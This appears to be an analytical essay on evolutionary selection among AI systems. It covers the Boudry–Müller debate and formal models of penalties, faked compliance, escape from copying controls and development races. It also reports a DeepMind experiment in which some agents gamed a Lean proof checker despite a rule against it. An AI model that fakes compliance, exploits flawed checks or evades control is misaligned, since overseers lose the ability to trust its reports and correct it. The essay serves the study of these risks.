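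Some of the evidence that open competition produces selfish behaviour comes from simulated worlds. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and used nearby hosts instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and further parasites then exploited the first ones. So cheating can evolve among programs that have no intelligence. But nobody judged the Tierra programs by their usefulness, so they are a poor guide to products that customers can cancel.

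The paper's most original argument is about the breeder scenario, where people remain in charge. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits, such as larger fruit or more milk, that don't affect people's control over breeding. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and people can control other species because their own cognitive capacity is superior, so successful breeding could weaken the developers' control over AI.

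Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that skill at one task need not bring a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. A coding agent that becomes better at finding security flaws also becomes better able to get around security, even if it develops no desire to do so.

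The covariance term of the Price equation shows what the two sides would have to measure. Let z be an AI variant's tendency to evade control, c its capability, and o the evasion that its breeders observe. If breeders make more copies of capable variants and fewer of those they catch, the number of copies is roughly

w = a + b·c − k·o

where a is a baseline, b is the reward for capability and k is the penalty for observed evasion. The selection on evasion is then

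Cov(w, z) = b·Cov(c, z) − k·Cov(o, z)

Suppose b and k are both 0.5, capability has a covariance of 0.1 with evasion, and observed evasion has a covariance of 0.4 with actual evasion. The result is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so selection makes evasion rarer. If the variants learn to hide most of what they do and the second covariance falls to 0.05, the result is 0.05 − 0.025 = +0.025, and evasion becomes more common even though the breeders punish it as severely as before. No general principle of evolution determines either covariance. In Boudry's chess example, Cov(c, z) is close to zero. Müller and colleagues expect it to be positive in evolvable AI, and they expect the breeders to see less and less of the evasion.

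### Imperfect limits on copying

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, a program that hunts down unauthorised copies of an AI system would leave behind the copies that are hardest to find.

The rule is correct about the direction of selection, but strong selection for evasion does not guarantee that evasion will appear. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 unauthorised systems, and each system makes two copies and then stops. If a security team removes 90 per cent of the copies, each system leaves 0.2 successors on average, and the population dies out after making about 2,500 copies in total. If one copy in 10,000 carries a heritable change that lets 60 per cent of its own copies escape removal,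 that variant leaves 1.2 successors on average and can spread. The chance that it ever arises is about 22 per cent.

| Copies that the team removes | Successors per ordinary system | Advantage of the evasive variant | Chance that the variant arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | None | Close to certain in the long run |
| 90% | 0.2 | 6 to 1 | About 22% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 60 to 1 | About 18% |

Stricter control gives the evasive variant a much larger advantage but makes it slightly less likely to arise. The outcome in this example depends mostly on whether ordinary systems can replace themselves and how many exist when the team starts work. With a million at the start, about 250 evasive variants would arise even at 90 per cent removal. Imperfect control that succeeds against a small outbreak can therefore fail against a large one. The example assumes a fixed rate of useful changes, which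 would be too optimistic for systems that could rewrite their own code in response to the search.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that people keep the reproduction of AI systems under central control, which must be "absolute and complete" according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release. They propose human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, checks on the origin of adapters and merged models, and routine tests that penalise deception. Central control would prevent selection among unapproved copies, but it would be difficult to impose on models whose weights anyone can already download. Regulators who cannot achieve complete control still have to decide which partial measures are worth having, and it is better to act early, while there are few copies to find.

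### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine?* as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a minimum that very different processes can meet. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree.

Godfrey-Smith compares populations along several dimensions, including the fidelity of copying and reproductive specialisation, meaning how far certain parts of an organism, such as eggs and sperm, do the reproducing. He also considers how smooth the fitness landscape is (in a smooth one, a small change to a design makes a small difference to its success) and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear reproductive specialisation,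 empires because they grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses because they copy themselves without mutation.

Boudry and Friederich place AI towards the marginal end of Godfrey-Smith's spectrum of Darwinian populations. They add two criteria to his: whether traits pass mainly from parent to offspring, and whether an intelligent agent directs the process.

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
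|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High but imperfect, with at most about one mutation in 10 billion DNA base pairs per generation in animals, plants and fungi | Depends on equipment and noise, and it is unclear whether copying errors will matter |
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate changes, including large leaps |
| Inheritance | From a few parents, which produces a branching tree | From many sources, including competitors, which tangles the branches |
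| Selection | No one chooses | Designers, customers and regulators choose with some foresight |

The comparison fills a gap in Hendrycks's argument, which treats almost any resemblance between one version and the next as sufficient. It also gives a reason to doubt forecasts that simply apply the slow accumulation of animal instincts to software. But a less Darwinian process is not necessarily safer. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing between AI lineages makes natural selection less effective, while Müller and colleagues are alarmed that it could let a harmful ability spread from one lineage to another. Both can be right, because borrowing makes selection harder to measure and also lets a trait spread to systems that share no recent ancestor.

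When designers direct variation, those who understand the system can avoid dangerous changes, but those who rely on a bad test will find bad variants sooner, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

### Domestication as control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. They take this test from biology, where it has intermediate cases. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard their domestication as incomplete.

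People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Those populations meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet selection has made the dogs less selfish towards people. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness, which follows only from unguided selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology.

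This criticism shows that "AI systems will become selfish" does not follow directly from "AI systems undergo selection". Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that competition make human preferences ineffective. He argues that it does, but the evidence has to come from markets and workplaces, since Lewontin's conditions do not provide it.

Boudry and Friederich think that AI remains domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. In 2026, Boudry made the stronger claim that AI had undergone "total domestication for all of its history".

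The word "total" is hard to defend without knowing what counts as controlling reproduction. A manager who approves each new model controls it in one sense. If her company's software automatically starts more copies of whichever agent closes the most support tickets, she can still turn the agents off, but she may never have considered which habits she is spreading. This is close to what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed merely by favouring certain individuals. He placed it between methodical selection, where breeders follow a plan, and natural selection. Boudry and Friederich discuss this middle category, and most AI users probably select this way.

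An AI system can therefore be domesticated without being adequately overseen. If customers keep renewing their subscriptions to a system because it flatters them or conceals its mistakes, an unwanted trait can spread without any AI being feral. The domestication criterion helps judge whether AI could continue to spread after everyone tried to stop it, but not whether anyone has noticed which traits are spreading.

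### Many breeders and a competitive market

Müller and colleagues object, in passages that Boudry quotes, that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors then shape which versions succeed. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack.

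Boudry replies that selection by thousands of separate people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and many of their choices were unconscious. He also expects people's diverse preferences to pull AI in different directions, making it less likely that all systems become selfish. An AI system that a criminal selects for attacks is harmful because of the criminal's intentions, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit.

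Both accounts accept that many people modify AI systems and that some of those people want harmful ones. Their main disagreement is whether to call this domestication. Either way, a developer who wants to withdraw a dangerous trait cannot recall copies that belong to somebody else. If Boudry is right about diversity, openly shared models should become more varied in how they treat people. But if nearly all users reward the same thing, such as finished work at low cost, the models could converge even though many people modify them.

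Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades.

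They acknowledge two differences. Regulators can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand deep learning. A third difference, which matters for oversight, is that AI failures can be harder to see. Passengers can punish unsafe airlines only because they learn of crashes, whereas a customer may never discover that an AI agent invented a figure in a report.

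Boudry and Friederich suggest that even AI systems that escaped human control might not undergo blind selection, because sufficiently intelligent systems would plan their own evolution. People would then have lost control without natural selection being the cause. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that dangerous selfishness is to be expected if AI systems compete for survival and reproduction over many generations without human supervision.

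### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into the letter that PNAS published in July 2026. In the letter, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. Müller and colleagues replied with two arguments that do not depend on feral AI.

They argued that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, or phenotype, and so will have trouble finding rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have normally worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry and Friederich had already mentioned the risks of breeding this way, citing edible potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active.

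The precedent shows that opaque breeding can work, but on a much smaller scale: a farmer whose new potato made somebody ill had planted only one field. If an AI model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the model then performs ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. This difference in scale supports the concern about oversight, although a rare failure is not necessarily a trait that selection has favoured.

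The paper also argued that AI systems are already deceptive, whether through evolution or training, and that deception gives them leverage over people. Boudry answered that real deception requires a "locus of interest", something that benefits from it. A moth doesn't understand its deceptive wing markings, but its genes become more common when the markings fool a predator. He claimed that a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He regards its false statements as imitations of human deception, just as a chatbot's declaration of love imitates human love.

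Much of this dispute is over the word "deception", but the claim about future spread is factual and probably too strong. Hendrycks lists appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job, and its user believes the report and keeps the agent, the false report has helped it survive. Boudry himself wrote in an earlier essay that deception seems to reduce fitness because companies retrain models against it, which is also an effect on future spread. Companies can respond only to deception they discover, so their response may not affect the rest.

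For support, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then shut down, so there is no lasting entity to preserve. His observation fits training, which is optimisation rather than selection.

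bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, replies to the more general idea that AI cannot evolve while it depends on people and hardware. Replicators don't need to build their own vehicles, and parasites rely on hosts that other genes have built. In AI, the replicators would be traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to be copied. Drexler's point concerns development, and deployment adds another stage, at which companies do withdraw whole models and customers do abandon whole products. But he is right that an agent that exists for five minutes has little to gain from protecting itself. If its habits spread, they will do so because somebody reuses the prompt, the notes or the weights behind it.

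The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to evolutionary language because it hides engineers' responsibility. When a company says that a system's harmful habit "evolved", it makes the results of its own training goals sound outside its control. Her objection is a good reason to name the people who set the goals, start the copies and collect the profits, but it isn't evidence against selection. A dog breeder is responsible for a vicious breed even though selection produced it.

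The two sides also disagree about how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues asked in PNAS whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a vast history of evolution in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant the comparison as a case for early regulation. They also cited tests in which some systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. According to The Brighter Side of News, their paper had said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. Even if some agents now have that ability, a lineage requires copies that persist, vary and make further copies.

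Finally, the two sides disagree about how much risk to accept. The authors invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle neglects the benefits of new technology, and he blames it for avoidable deaths caused by opposition to nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

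### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is competition in a market "natural selection"? | Definition | Agreement on whether the term includes selection by people |
| Can a system without interests "deceive"? | Definition | Agreement on the term; researchers can measure false statements either way |
| Does greater capability bring more evasion? | Fact | Tests of evasion on models that differ in capability but had similar training |
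| Do misleading systems stay in use longer? | Fact | Records of which systems customers keep, with independent checks of their honesty |
| Do people still control how AI is copied? | Both | A definition of control, then records of who or what starts each copy |
| Should governments act before the evidence is clear? | Values | A judgement about the costs of acting too early and too late |

Rana and Singh propose a first step towards answering the factual questions. To judge whether an agent system can "become a lineage", they would inspect it for five properties: the ability to start new instances by itself, heritable material such as prompts or memories, ways to produce variation, selection pressures such as rewards or market success, and access to an environment such as a web browser or cloud computers.

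A system could have all five properties and still spread only habits that its users like. Theory can predict what will happen to a heritable trait once its carriers have an advantage. Whether carriers of an unwanted trait have an advantage now, and how large it is, depends on what people reward and how much they notice. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that capable agents could break out of a test environment, but an investigator would still have to find out whether agents that broke out left more successors than agents that stayed inside.

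## What mathematical models predict about selection under human control

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have modelled selection under human control in two draft papers from November 2026. One covers what happens when people penalise AI systems for misbehaving. The other compares how quickly behaviour changes under different kinds of evolution.

### Penalties that work and penalties that backfire

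In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, each individual is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An instance normally earns enough to finance m instances in the next cycle. A self-directed instance spends all its earnings on more copies of itself, while an aligned instance spends a fraction c of them on a service to people.

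People evaluate the instances and cut the copying of those they judge self-directed by a fraction π, the penalty. At a penalty of 0.3, such an instance loses 30 per cent of its copies. Evaluators misjudge both kinds of instance with probability ε. Four heritable types compete:

| Type | What it does | Copies per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts everything into copying, and avoids the penalty only when evaluators make a mistake | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] |
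| Compliant | Provides the service at cost c, but evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Outwardly compliant | Stays self-directed but spends c_D on looking compliant, which always works | m(1 − c_D) |
| Escaping | Spends c_E on copying itself through channels that people do not control | m(1 − c_E) |

The type with the most copies per generation eventually takes over. Compliance beats self-direction if (1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π. Collecting the terms in π gives a lower limit for the penalty:

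π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

Compliance beats outward compliance if (1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − c_D, which gives an upper limit:

π < (c_D − c) / (ε(1 − c))

If escaping is less of a burden than faking compliance, c_E replaces c_D. The upper limit exists because evaluators sometimes penalise honest instances by mistake. A harsher penalty harms those instances more, but never affects instances that fake compliance or escape.

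Lo and Zhao work through a case with c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20. The penalty range runs from 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, to 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. The table shows the copies per generation, divided by m, for a penalty below, inside and above this range.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Outwardly compliant | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
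| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The range of penalties that favour compliance depends heavily on the error rate. With the same costs, an error rate of 0.20 narrows the range to between 0.161 and 0.278, and at error rates above about 0.27 no penalty favours compliance. At error rates below about 0.056 the range has no upper limit, so people could stop all copying of instances they judge self-directed without giving fakers an advantage.

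The relative effort of faking and complying matters even more. In the worked case, faking compliance takes more effort than complying. If it took less, the upper limit would be negative, and no penalty would favour real compliance, however accurately evaluators judged the other types. Which takes less effort probably varies with the task. An agent can easily claim to have run a safety check, but it would struggle to fake a program that has to work.

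A harsh penalty can also look successful at first. Suppose 98 per cent of instances start out self-directed, 1 per cent truly compliant and 1 per cent faking compliance. With a penalty of 0.9, only about 3 per cent are self-directed after five generations, but the fakers (53 per cent) already outnumber the truly compliant (44 per cent). With a penalty of 0.3, which favours true compliance, about 96 per cent are still self-directed after five generations. Officials who relied on the evaluators' results would probably prefer the harsh penalty.

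At 0.9, the fakers' advantage over compliant instances is less than 4 per cent per generation. If they competed only with compliant instances, fakers would need about 124 generations to grow from 1 per cent to half of the population. That is 31 years if a generation lasts three months, but four months for prompts or notes that agents copy every day. So selection can defeat oversight in the penalty model, but at these values it would do so slowly among model versions.

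### What happens when control ends

Lo and Zhao then remove the penalties. Aligned behaviour still lowers an instance's fitness by c, so unless people reward it in some other way, aligned instances become a smaller share of the population in every generation. If c = 0.05 and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) of its starting value in that time. If aligned instances outnumbered the others by 99 to 1 when the penalties ended, they would still make up 88 per cent of the population a human generation later.

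The controls affect how long the decline takes but not where it ends, as long as the type that selection favours is still present. If people had eliminated every fully self-directed instance, the population would settle on the least aligned type that remained, unless mutation produced an even less aligned one.

In the model, aligned behaviour can outlast control if people continue to treat aligned instances better. Instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them. A lineage with some aligned instances grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better from failures if people restore aligned instances first.

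Let p be the chance of such a failure in each generation. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's capacity to restore itself with people's capacity to restore it. Without other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, perfect targeting and no self-repair give f* = 0.20. The share falls to zero if the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. It also falls to zero if the lineage cannot restore itself at all but s is below about 0.855. Rewards in normal times can do better than this. If the extra reward that an aligned instance expects covers the cost c, selection favours full alignment, even when failures are rare.

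The decline can be hard to detect in an early survey. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people continued to restore instances selectively after penalties and other rewards ended. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the average aligned share stayed at or above 0.87 during the first human generation, even though selection was moving it towards 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The typical population took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those values.

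### Who pays for checking

People can restore or reward the right instances only if they check how the instances behave, and checking takes effort. The coevolution model includes people who check and people who help AI instances indiscriminately. Only the checkers make this effort, but everyone may benefit from the aligned behaviour it encourages, a shared benefit that economists call a public good. If the benefit is fully shared, checkers always do worse than the rest, and selection among people eliminates checking.

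Checking can survive if checkers keep part of the benefit, but only when enough people already check. A few checkers have too little influence on which AI instances spread, so their effort brings them no benefit. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-repair, more than 71 per cent of people would have to check without error before selection favoured any aligned behaviour.

In this part of the model, people inherit the habit of checking, and it dies out because checkers have fewer descendants. That is an odd picture of how oversight declines today, but companies also have an incentive not to pay for checking. A company that tests an open model thoroughly pays the full cost, and rivals that use the same model benefit from whatever it fixes. Governments usually deal with such problems through taxes or legal duties, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out complex institutions.

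An appendix describes another way control could weaken. People who can manage without AI give up a fraction c_H of their growth in normal times, but only they reproduce when AI fails. If failures occur with probability p_H per human generation, selection favours a population in which a share p_H/c_H can manage without AI. With c_H = 0.3, reducing the failure probability from 6 to 3 per cent lowers this share from 20 to 10 per cent. Lo and Zhao assume that the penalty people can impose is proportional to this share, so more reliable AI leads to weaker control. Hendrycks predicted something similar, describing supervisors who stop checking after months without a mistake.

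### How fast behaviour changes

In the speed paper, Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations a population needs to adapt when its environment changes. Each individual chooses between two actions. Action *a* succeeds with probability p and action *b* with probability 1 − p, and only individuals that chose the successful action reproduce, leaving m offspring each. Because everyone faces the same outcome, a lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded. If a fraction f of the lineage chooses *a*, its expected logarithmic growth is

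log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. Growth regret is the shortfall from that maximum:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In information theory, this expression is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the probabilities in the environment with those in the lineage's behaviour. For example, if p changes from 0.4 to 0.6 and a lineage keeps f at 0.4, its regret is 0.081, so it grows about 8 per cent less per generation than a lineage that has adapted.

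Darwinian evolution, which relies on selection alone, adapts at a long-run rate of 2Δ, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour. Under Lamarckian evolution, learning closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation, which gives a rate of −2 log(1 − λ). Agent-directed evolution also keeps whichever variant is closest to the target, which adds a term to the Lamarckian rate.

The table gives Lo and Zhao's simulated results for the change from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 is adapted at the start, λ is 0.10, and a variant can close up to half of the remaining gap.

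| Mechanism | Generations to remove 90% of regret | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mostly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. The long-run Darwinian rate, 0.162, is not far below the Lamarckian rate of 0.211. Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 here. When Lo and Zhao reduced λ to 0.01, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations to remove 99 per cent of its regret, more than the 145 needed by selection alone.

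Agent-directed evolution is faster partly because the model assumes that every variant moves towards the target and only the distance is random. In practice, changes to a prompt or program often make it worse. Even a single variant, with no selection among alternatives, reduces the time from 22 generations to 6.2, so most of the gain comes from the assumed direction and much less from picking the best of several variants.

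In the Price equation, inherited learning counts as transmission, not selection. If the speed model is roughly right about today's agents, a habit that becomes common within a few generations is more likely to come from learning or search than from selection, especially if it was initially rare.

### More search against the wrong test

A wider search also speeds up adaptation when the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. If the evaluator's target differs from the true optimum, agents in Lo and Zhao's model approach that target exactly as fast as they would the optimum. Their scores keep improving, but their true regret settles above zero.

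A slightly wrong test can mislead agents for much longer than a badly wrong one, because natural selection corrects small errors more slowly. Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 and the right behaviour starts with one individual in 10,000. If the evaluator's target is 0.3, the better lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation relative to the misled one, and the two are equally common after about 50 generations. If the target is 0.5, the relative growth is only about 2 per cent, and reaching equal numbers takes about 460 generations.

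Selection corrects the error only because Lo and Zhao define the true optimum as whatever makes a lineage grow. In a market, a lineage could grow by flattering customers. The coevolution model separates growth from benefit to people, and in that model selection can work against people. The speed paper alone would therefore give too favourable a picture of selection.

### AI systems that design their successors

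*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) also assumes that people control copying but not variation. Each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. That amount is the program's fitness. The possible programs form an infinite tree in which a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem states that average fitness cannot fall if there is no mutation. In Harris's tree it can fall, even to zero, because a successful program may design poor successors. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the geometric mean of the factors by which a lineage multiplies each generation. Bad generations weigh more heavily in a geometric mean than in an arithmetic one. A lineage that alternately multiplies by 1 and by 4 has an arithmetic mean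 of 2.5 but a geometric mean of 2, so in the long run it loses to a lineage that always multiplies by 2.2.

Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest value the programs can reach under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper bound, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants all stay the same. A company does something similar when it keeps an old model available while trying out new ones.

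It follows that if a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success in deceiving the people who judge it, evolution selects for both. As in Lo and Zhao's penalty model, an unwanted trait spreads even though people control all the copying, because they choose what to copy using a judgement that AI systems can influence. Boudry's point that AI remains domesticated therefore does not rebut either model.

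Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but Lo and Zhao's result about wrong targets shows that it isn't enough, because even a perfectly objective test can measure the wrong thing. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs do not change how they design successors in response to other systems or to people.

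### Races between companies

Formal models of development races apply similar reasoning to companies. An early example, *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019), uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones gain imitators. In the model, a safe company pays for precautions and develops at speed 1, while an unsafe company skips them and develops at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

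A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), gives the payoffs. The race takes W rounds at normal speed and ends in a prize, B. An unsafe company finishes in W/s rounds, so against a safe rival it gains sB/W per round from the prize, but with probability p_r it loses everything to a disaster.

A simplified version of the model counts only the prize and assumes that equal rivals split it. Against a safe rival, a safe company expects B/(2W) per round and an unsafe one expects (1 − p_r)sB/W, so the unsafe company expects more if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s). But two unsafe companies each expect less than two safe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe development is 50 per cent faster, these limits are about 67 and 33 per cent. When the risk of disaster lies between them, each company gains by being unsafe against a safe rival, although both would do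 better if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

Below 33 per cent, the companies do better if both take the risk. Punishing all unsafe development can then hold back useful innovation, as *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) found for some short races. However, in the baseline model, a disaster sets back the company that took the risk. Harm to other people would strengthen the case for regulation.

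In the race model, the trait that spreads is a company's decision to skimp on safety. Managers know about the decision and could reverse it, so by the tests set out earlier its spread is product iteration under competitive pressure. The model gives a reason to expect weaker oversight, but it does not show that any AI system gets copied more because it misbehaves.

### What would count against the models

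Lo and Zhao call the parameter ranges in their coevolution paper illustrative and say they have not calibrated them. Their best-grounded figure, 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, follows from the length of a release cycle. They have no record of past events from which to estimate the chance of a failure that disables a whole lineage. The numbers in the speed paper are examples, and Harris proves theorems without estimating anything. Han and colleagues vary the speed of unsafe development and the risk of disaster to see where each strategy wins.

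Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters to find out how demanding their conditions are. Selection favoured enough aligned behaviour for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. When they added a reward worth 20 per cent of an instance's normal earnings, the figure rose to 36.4 per cent. They warn against reading either number as a probability, because both depend on the parameter ranges they chose.

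No observation can refute a theorem, but observations can show that its assumptions do not fit real AI systems.

| Model | Main assumption to test | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Honest agents lose more from mistaken penalties as penalties rise, and fakers pay nothing | Independent checks find that real compliance keeps growing under penalties above the calculated limit |
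| Erosion after control ends | Aligned behaviour costs copies unless somebody rewards it | Aligned variants hold their share among freely copied models without special treatment |
| Speed of adaptation | Learning and search usually move towards the evaluator's target | Agents that search more against a faulty test take no less time to reach the behaviour it rewards |
| Self-designing AI | Deceiving evaluators earns a program extra computing power | Programs that deceive evaluators receive no more computing power than equally capable honest ones |
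| Development races | Unsafe companies finish sooner | Companies that skip precautions lose as much time to failures and repairs as they save |

The most useful measurement for the question of oversight would be how many resources an agent needs to fake compliance compared with complying, because no penalty works in Lo and Zhao's model if faking takes fewer. A developer could estimate this by training some agents to do a job properly and others only to pass the inspection, then comparing the computing time each group uses.

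## Experiments on competing and self-modifying AI systems

Evolving programs exploited their designers' mistakes long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolved algorithms and simulated organisms. In many accounts, the programs subverted the researchers' intentions or exposed unnoticed bugs. Such experiments typically select by a criterion that people set, copying the variants that score best on a test. The accounts show that selection can find a flaw in a test, but not how often this happens, because researchers tend to retell the cases that surprised them.

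More recent experiments use AI systems that can read one another's work and rewrite their own code. In these systems, an unwanted behaviour can also spread when agents imitate it or when developers accidentally train a model to do it.

### Google DeepMind's swarm of agents

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents shared the same weights and core prompts, but each had a randomly assigned mathematical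 persona.

The agents could post on a public board, send one another messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the platform added it to the library and closed that problem to everyone else. The agents' instructions required genuine proofs and ruled out credit for any attempt to bypass the checks. But the checker only looked for banned keywords, compared the file with a template and confirmed that the code compiled, which did not establish that a proof proved the intended statement.

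In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a way to make the checker accept a trivial statement in place of the real conjecture. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used this flaw to "solve" the other 34 problems, about twice as fast as they had solved the first 37. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
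|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule against it |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Declined to use the flaw, and warned other agents or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed the flaw |

Only 38 agents learned of the flaw, and 24 of them declined to use it. The false proofs spread much further through the library, where they made up 34 of the 71 accepted solutions. More agents might have started cheating if the problems had not run out.

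The converts' written reasoning gives some idea of why they changed. One wrote that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because other agents' false proofs had passed without consequence. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 472* that some honest agents repeatedly lost problems they were working on to cheating agents that put in a fraction of the effort.

The whistleblowers sent warnings, filed bug reports and proposed stronger checks, but none of this stopped the cheating. Nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run, and the researchers read the messages only afterwards. The agents also could not remove false proofs, block other agents or reopen problems (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). A warning could discourage another agent from cheating, but false solutions stayed in place once the checker had accepted them.

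Very little of this was selection among agents, because nobody made extra copies of the successful ones or shut down the others. If each agent counts as its own single successor, the covariance term in the Price equation is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise in cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. The one small exception was a whistleblower quitting the simulation, which slightly raised the share of cheats among the remaining agents.

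Selection probably acted on the techniques in the shared files. False proofs passed the checker quickly and entered the library, where other agents worked out the method and copied it into their own notes. People controlled the experiment, but no person chose which techniques spread, so this was a small ecosystem scenario.

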